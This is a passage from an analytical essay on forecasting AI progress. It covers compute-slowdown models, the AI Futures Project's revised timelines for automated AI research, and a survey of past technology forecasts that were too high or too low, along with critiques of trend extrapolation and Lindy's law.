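The accounts differ most clearly in what they imply for a year in which computing budgets stop growing so fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat the time horizon as a function of effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves according to

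dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where E is the computing power used for experiments. This is the research equation again, with φ written as 1 − β, but with experiments in place of researchers.

If E grows at a steady rate g, A eventually grows at λg/β. If C also grows at g, effective compute grows at g·(1 + λ/β), which is proportional to g. Time horizons and computing power have both grown roughly exponentially, so their growth rates should be proportional too. Better algorithms cannot make up for slower growth in computing power, because in this model they also come from computing.

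Suppose the growth in computing slows from fourfold to twofold a year. On a logarithmic scale this is half the rate, so the doubling time of the time horizon would rise from, say, 4.3 months to 8.6, and a tenfold increase would take 29 months instead of 14. The full effect would be delayed, because algorithms would keep benefiting for a time from the earlier growth.

In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Becker said that physical limits such as electricity supply may be manageable until 2030, but that even the largest companies and states cannot keep raising their spending indefinitely. On Anthropic's figures, fourfold annual growth would take spending from $40 billion a year in late 2026 to $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in 2028 and about $2.6 trillion in 2029. Becker also said that the proportional model holds only as long as software cannot improve itself without more computing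 power. Because the model assumes that this self-improvement does not happen, it cannot be used to show that the effect is weak.

The table shows roughly what each account predicts for Anthropic in 2027. The unit is a year of progress at the pace before October 2025, and the right-hand column gives the eventual effect of halving the growth rate of computing.

| Account | Spending keeps growing fourfold | Growth slows to twofold |
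|---|---|---|
| Feedback with λ + φ above 1 | More than 2, and rising during the year | Lower, but still accelerating |
| Rising inputs | About 2, and steady | About 1 |
| Catching up with other companies | 1 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

A steady factor of 2 in 2027 would fit a loop close to the threshold and rising inputs equally well, so it would not show which was the cause. Comparing companies would help more. If the use of AI drives the acceleration, other developers with similar models should speed up by a similar amount, even those whose budgets grow more slowly.

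The loop could also strengthen suddenly. According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from nearly useless to superhuman within a few years because persistence let it exploit many neglected ideas. The comparison is weaker where research depends on expensive experiments, because checking a proof takes far fewer resources than a large training run.

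### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts through 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, executive director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

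The original forecast depended on how long a time horizon such a system would need. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this a huge weakness, because nobody knows which time horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They estimated how quickly the gain in speed doubles, where a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has a gain of 0.5. Their forecast dates hardly changed.

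The large change came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

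They used several methods, most of which point to 2027.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of AI's effect on their productivity | Mid-2028 |
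| Run the project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all of them rely on data from Anthropic. One method and one version of another are based on the self-reports that METR considered very weak.

The most important input is the project's estimate, derived from METR's report, that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Roughly, if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7, which gives the factor of 1.7. The same calculation with the factor of 1.4 for all developers gives 1.3. According to thezvi, that is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, and it would not have justified moving a forecast by three years. The published evidence is not enough to choose between 1.3 and 1.7, because the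 80% is METR's guess and Anthropic redacted most of the basis for it.

In August, the project's own model had also given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November, even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. For anyone who still trusted that figure, raising the chance from 4% to 50% would take evidence about 24 times as likely under a speed-up of 1.7 or more as under a smaller one. Lifland and colleagues instead kept the model and discarded the runs that did not match, so the February date comes from combinations of assumptions that they had thought improbable three months earlier. They acknowledge that they could not establish why the model had been wrong. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

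The straight-line method avoids some of these problems because it requires no further acceleration and does not depend on what caused the recent acceleration. It does require the faster pace to last through 2027 and gains on well-specified tasks to carry over to research judgement, a link METR describes as uncertain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

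## The case against extrapolation and the record of past forecasts

Several of the methods that now point to 2027 extend a recent trend in a straight line. Critics have objected to such forecasts for decades, and the dates of many old forecasts have passed, so we can compare the objections with what happened.

### Why a certain end gives no date

The most common objection is that nothing grows forever. Matter, energy, money and people are finite, so every real quantity has an upper limit, and a quantity that grows by a constant percentage would pass any limit in a finite time. The argument is sound, but it establishes only the latest date by which the growth must stop.

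The physicist Tom Murphy gives an example in *Ruthless Extrapolation*, a post on the blog Do the Math. Once aeroplanes began crossing the Atlantic, crossing times fell by 5.7% a year, to a little over three hours in the supersonic Concorde. At that rate, a crossing would have taken 19 minutes in 2012 and would take 2 minutes in 2050, and aircraft would have to fly faster than light by 2200. The trend therefore had to end by then, but it ended in the 1970s because supersonic flight cost too much. Crossings became slower again when airlines retired the Concorde.

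The argument that exponential growth must end can also mislead, if readers take it to mean that the end is near. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* recounts that Gordon Moore said in 2005 that his own trend could not last, because of "the nature of exponentials". He was right, but the number of transistors on the largest chips has since risen more than a hundredfold. Predicting when growth will end also requires an estimate of how near the limit is, which can rarely be made from the growth curve alone.

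### Fast trends stand out partly by luck

Forecasters tend to notice trends that have risen quickly, and some of those rose quickly because of a run of good years. Future progress on these trends should therefore be slower on average than past progress, even if nothing about the technology changes.

This effect shrinks as the record gets longer. Suppose that technologies' true rates of improvement average 7% a year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that yearly noise has a standard deviation of 15 points. Over ten years, the noise typically throws off the measured rate by about 4.7 points. If a technology has improved by 20% a year over that period, the best estimate of its true rate is about 14%. With forty years of improvement at 20%, the best estimate rises to about 18%.

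This selection bias is a good reason to discount a trend with a short record, and it fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. It is a weak reason to doubt a trend as long as Moore's law. The same bias affects the record of failed forecasts, because people remember the most absurd ones best.

### Computing as a misleading model

Vaclav Smil, who writes about energy and the history of technology, argues in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum) that the success of chips has given people false expectations of everything else. He calculated how fast other basic technologies had improved.

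| Technology | Period | Improvement per year | Years to double (or halve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US corn yields | Since 1950 | 2% | 35 |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% | 46 |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 |
| Fuel efficiency of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 |
| Energy needed to make steel | 1950–2010 | 1.7% | 41 |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 12 |
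| Components on a chip | Since the 1970s | 46% | 1.5 |

Smil's annual growth rate for chips assumes a doubling every 18 months. Transistor counts have actually doubled every two years, which would make the rate 35%, still more than ten times most of his other rates. The speed of intercontinental travel has hardly changed since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958.

These figures show that nobody should assume food, steel or transport will grow at computing's rate, but not that computing itself will slow down. "Everything else" is also too broad a category. The Technium, Kevin Kelly's blog, once grouped solar panels and batteries with transport as energy technologies that generally don't double the way information technologies do. Solar module prices have since kept halving in less than seven years.

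Other critics compare computing with transport. *The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) takes up an argument by the novelist Charles Stross, who noted that a graph of computing power before 1900 looks much like a graph of maximum speed. Around 1950 people expected transport to keep getting faster, but its speed levelled off, so Frase thought that microprocessors were probably on an S-curve too. The comparison shows that a steep curve can flatten, but not where on the curve computing was in 2011. Since then, the speed of AI chips has doubled about every year and a half.

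### Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against extrapolating AI progress. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that AI systems that improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In Nick Bostrom's model of this process, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

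Thorstad first argues that growth this fast and prolonged is very unusual, so claims of it need strong evidence, and he thinks its defenders have offered little. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that a 10% gain in one system's intelligence would bring at least a 10% gain in the next, because the modest gap between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It cannot show that the same proportion will hold over many rounds of improvement.

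He then gives reasons to expect a slowdown:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after inflation. AI researchers would face the same pond.
- **Bottlenecks.** A single slow step holds back the whole process, and chip factories, mines and power plants take time to build.
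- **Physical constraints.** Heat, energy, capital and the size of atoms limit hardware.
- **Weak returns to computing.** Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing brought only steady gains.

Diminishing returns to research are compatible with an intelligence explosion if AI researchers multiply faster than ideas become scarce, which is the condition λ + φ > 1. Thorstad is right that even mild diminishing returns build up over many rounds, but the growth in research effort builds up too. The bottleneck argument implies a limit on the total speed-up, but not when that limit takes effect. METR looked for serious bottlenecks at Anthropic and expected none in the next 12 months, though it was not confident.

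The argument about computing depends on the choice of scale, since Elo ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially and wrote that nobody had. Ten months after his paper appeared, METR published its time horizons, which do grow exponentially. They bear directly on how much work an AI system can do, though they do not measure intelligence.

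Thorstad does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. His case is strongest against hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude, and he cites the 1960 forecast of infinite population, which supports him. His case is much weaker against a forecast that AI will keep improving at its recent pace for three more years, because exponential growth over a few years is common in technology.

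### Forecasts that were too high

The official air speed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 2,456 km/h in 1959, a gain of 8% a year. At that pace it would have reached about 8,800 km/h in 1976 and 425,000 km/h today, more than ten times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. In 1976 an SR-71 Blackbird set a record of 3,530 km/h, which still stands for crewed jets. Ramjets had reached their practical limit at about that speed, and no government wanted to pay for a successor.

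Extrapolating the same record could also give a forecast that was too low. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record had been rising by about 26 km/h a year when Britain's Fairey Delta 2 raised it by 499 km/h in March 1956, equal to 19 years of progress at that rate. From then until 1965 the record rose by about 208 km/h a year. Extending that trend to 1976 would have given a forecast of about 5,600 km/h, which was 60% too high.

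*How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, published in 1961 by the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, describes a more ambitious curve. In 1953, Air Force officers plotted the top speeds of horses, ships, trains and aircraft, and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe reached escape velocity in January 1959. Stine wrote after these events, so his account may make the forecast sound more precise than it was. But experts at the time were much too cautious. In early 1958, a magazine that pooled scientific opinion published a forecast that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980, but Yuri Gagarin did so in 1961.

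Stine then extended the curve and wrote that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, points out that the curves joined four or five unrelated histories into one line. Each new vehicle had been faster than the last, but that gave no reason to expect another vehicle after the rocket, and relativity rules out infinite speed.

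Energy use is a less extreme example. Americans used about 35 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 1950 and 76 in 1973, a rise of 3.4% a year. At that rate they would have used about 190 in 2000, but they used about 99. The oil crisis of 1973 raised prices, and people switched to more efficient cars, buildings and machines. Forecasts for nuclear power were further off. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but 104 were operating that year.

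Nuclear costs were rising when experts underestimated them about threefold, so extending the cost trend would have given a closer forecast. The experts' error therefore did not come from extrapolation.

Kurzweil's extrapolation overestimated computing power per dollar in 2023 by a factor of nearly 200. He also predicted how people would use computers, which adds another source of error. In 1999 he expected that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to speech-recognition software. The software eventually became good enough, but most people still type. According to Broderick, a team at British Telecommunications predicted in 1996 that the average Western lifespan would reach 100 years by 2020. In Britain it was about 81 that year.

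Predictions about jobs fail in a similar way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that computers would make radiologists obsolete within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that cheaper interpretation led hospitals to order more scans, and that radiologists do much more than read them. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who never talked to patients. The employment forecast failed even though the technology advanced, with US regulators having now approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans.

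### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts of solar power have been too low for years. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, forecast in its 2009 *World Energy Outlook* that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016 and was about 2,000 by the end of 2024.

The IEA's figures imply growth of about 12% a year, although capacity had grown by about 38% a year since 2000. Continuing the 38% trend would have predicted about 2,900 gigawatts for 2024, nearly 50% too high. The IEA's figures implied about 120 gigawatts, too low by a factor of 16. The agency describes its scenarios as consequences of particular policies rather than as predictions, which excuses part of the error, but it kept publishing outlooks in which growth levelled off. Astral Codex Ten notes a similar pattern in the United Nations' projections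 for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing while it continued at the same pace.

Experts have also been predicting the end of Moore's law for half a century. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead, of the California Institute of Technology, calculated the smallest transistor that physics would allow and concluded that chips could hold at most 10–100 million transistors per square centimetre. NVIDIA's H100 holds nearly 10 billion per square centimetre, about a hundred times their upper figure. Their physics was sound for the transistors they studied, but engineers later lowered the voltages and changed the insulators and the shape of the transistor.

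Not all such announcements were wrong. Murphy wrote in the early 2010s that physical limits were ending Moore's law, and pointed out that processors were gaining cores instead of speed. The cost of computing on ordinary processors did fall much more slowly after 2015, but the number of transistors on the largest chips kept doubling about every two years. In 2024 Thorstad wrote that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others thought it had already ended. Whether these forecasters are right depends on which hardware trends they count.

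### Forecasts of AI since 2024

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with the results. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

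| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
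| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, and he had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats the first rise as a gain of two points will expect another two points next.

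The rows in the table are not fully independent evidence, because they all reflect the same surge in AI progress. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same cautious forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Extrapolating from the older trend also did badly, since METR's original seven-month doubling time underestimated the best models by early 2026. Forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

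The leaders of AI companies were the main exception to the pattern. Todd reckons that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. That helps explain why AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions, gives such a different impression. Of the five predictions settled by August 2026, only the one that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses came from three company leaders (Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei) and Hinton.

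In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its models wrote over 90% of the company's own code in September 2026, a year after the end of that period, and the figure covers only one company. The Ledger counts the forecast as a miss because it did not come true by the predicted date. If forecasts were scored by how far off their dates were, Amodei's would score much better than Hinton's.

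A forecast can also identify what drives progress and still give the wrong date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it. Her estimate centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with predicting that more computing would drive AI progress, but judges her date about twenty years too late. Her model assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, whereas the 2024 estimate was every eight months. The article's judgement relies on other forecasts, which now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, because the outcome is not yet known.

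### Extrapolation against expert judgement

Individual successes and failures cannot show which method is better, because a critic can always choose the examples. A fair test applies both methods to the same technologies at the same dates. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran the first systematic test of this kind, on six energy technologies, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected experts' estimates of future costs, made their own forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law using only data from before each forecast date, and compared both with actual costs in 2019.

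The extrapolations' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods were still too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes had sped up progress across the energy sector.

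The evidence is limited. No forecast covered more than ten years, and the technologies share policies and suppliers, so they are not six separate tests. Even if they were, the errors would be on the high side in at least five of six cases 11% of the time by chance alone. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, warns against concluding that extrapolation beats experts in general.

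Other studies also find weaknesses in expert estimates. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind-power specialists surveyed in 2020 expected future costs about 50% lower than specialists had predicted five years earlier.

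Social pressure may partly explain why forecasts have been too cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast. He also warned that scarce materials could limit how far prices fall.

Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics than when asked to guess its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and others in which experts rated how complex a technology is and how much each installation must be customised. The researchers then used the past learning rates of similar technologies to forecast costs. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs, though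 wide ranges make overlap easier.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed Lindy's law as a default for forecasters who have no useful theory of a trend. They should expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so it would have about seven more years to run.

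The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted t years and will last T years in total, the fraction t/T is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least r more years only if t/T is at most t/(t + r), so

chance of lasting at least r more years = t/(t + r)

With t = 7 and r = 2, the chance is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance of an end within two years. When r equals t, the chance is one half, so the median is seven more years. The average is infinite because the formula leaves a substantial chance of extremely long lives. The 95% range runs from about two months to 273 years.

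Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers. If one last erupted ten minutes ago, the same formula gives an 86% chance that it will erupt within the next hour. If the other last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

The answer depends on what counts as the trend. The faster pace of AI progress that began with reasoning models in September 2024 was only 20 months old in May 2026, so if that is the trend, the chance that it ends within two years rises to about 55%. The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful because people tend to ask whether a trend will last when it has just become spectacular or has just shown signs of trouble. And the rule ignores the natural lifespan that many processes have, so it gives an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160.

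Even so, the rule guards against overconfidence better than some more elaborate models. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DRAM had fallen for 37 years, and their error formula gave less than a 1% chance of the flat decade that followed. Alexander's rule gives a 21% chance that the trend would end within ten years. This is only one case, and we know about it because the trend ended, so it does not show that the rule's probabilities are accurate.

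When forecasters understand a mechanism well enough to estimate how far away its limit is, they should use that knowledge instead of the rule. An epidemiologist who knows how many people are still susceptible can forecast when an epidemic will slow, however long it has lasted. Engineers could have calculated that ramjets would reach their limit near 3,500 km/h. By 2000 chip designers could measure how quickly leakage was growing, which was a much better guide to the end of Dennard scaling than the 26 years the trend had already lasted. Gambhir (2021) similarly argues that forecasters should adjust learning curves for material shortages and limits on efficiency.

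The limit must apply to every practical way of doing the job, though, not only to the current design. Hoeneisen and Mead understood their transistors very well but were still wrong by a factor of a hundred, because others found ways to build different transistors. Ge and colleagues had no measured limit when they put the ceiling on AI time horizons at about 200 minutes, and the best models soon passed it.

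AI is a mixed case, because forecasters understand its inputs better than its outputs. If Anthropic's spending on computing kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion in 2029, so that growth rate will almost certainly fall within about three years. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend only a 30% chance of ending in that time, so it is a poor guide to spending on computing. The budget limit is weaker evidence of a slowdown in AI capability, because better algorithms or automated research could make up for some of the slower growth in computing.
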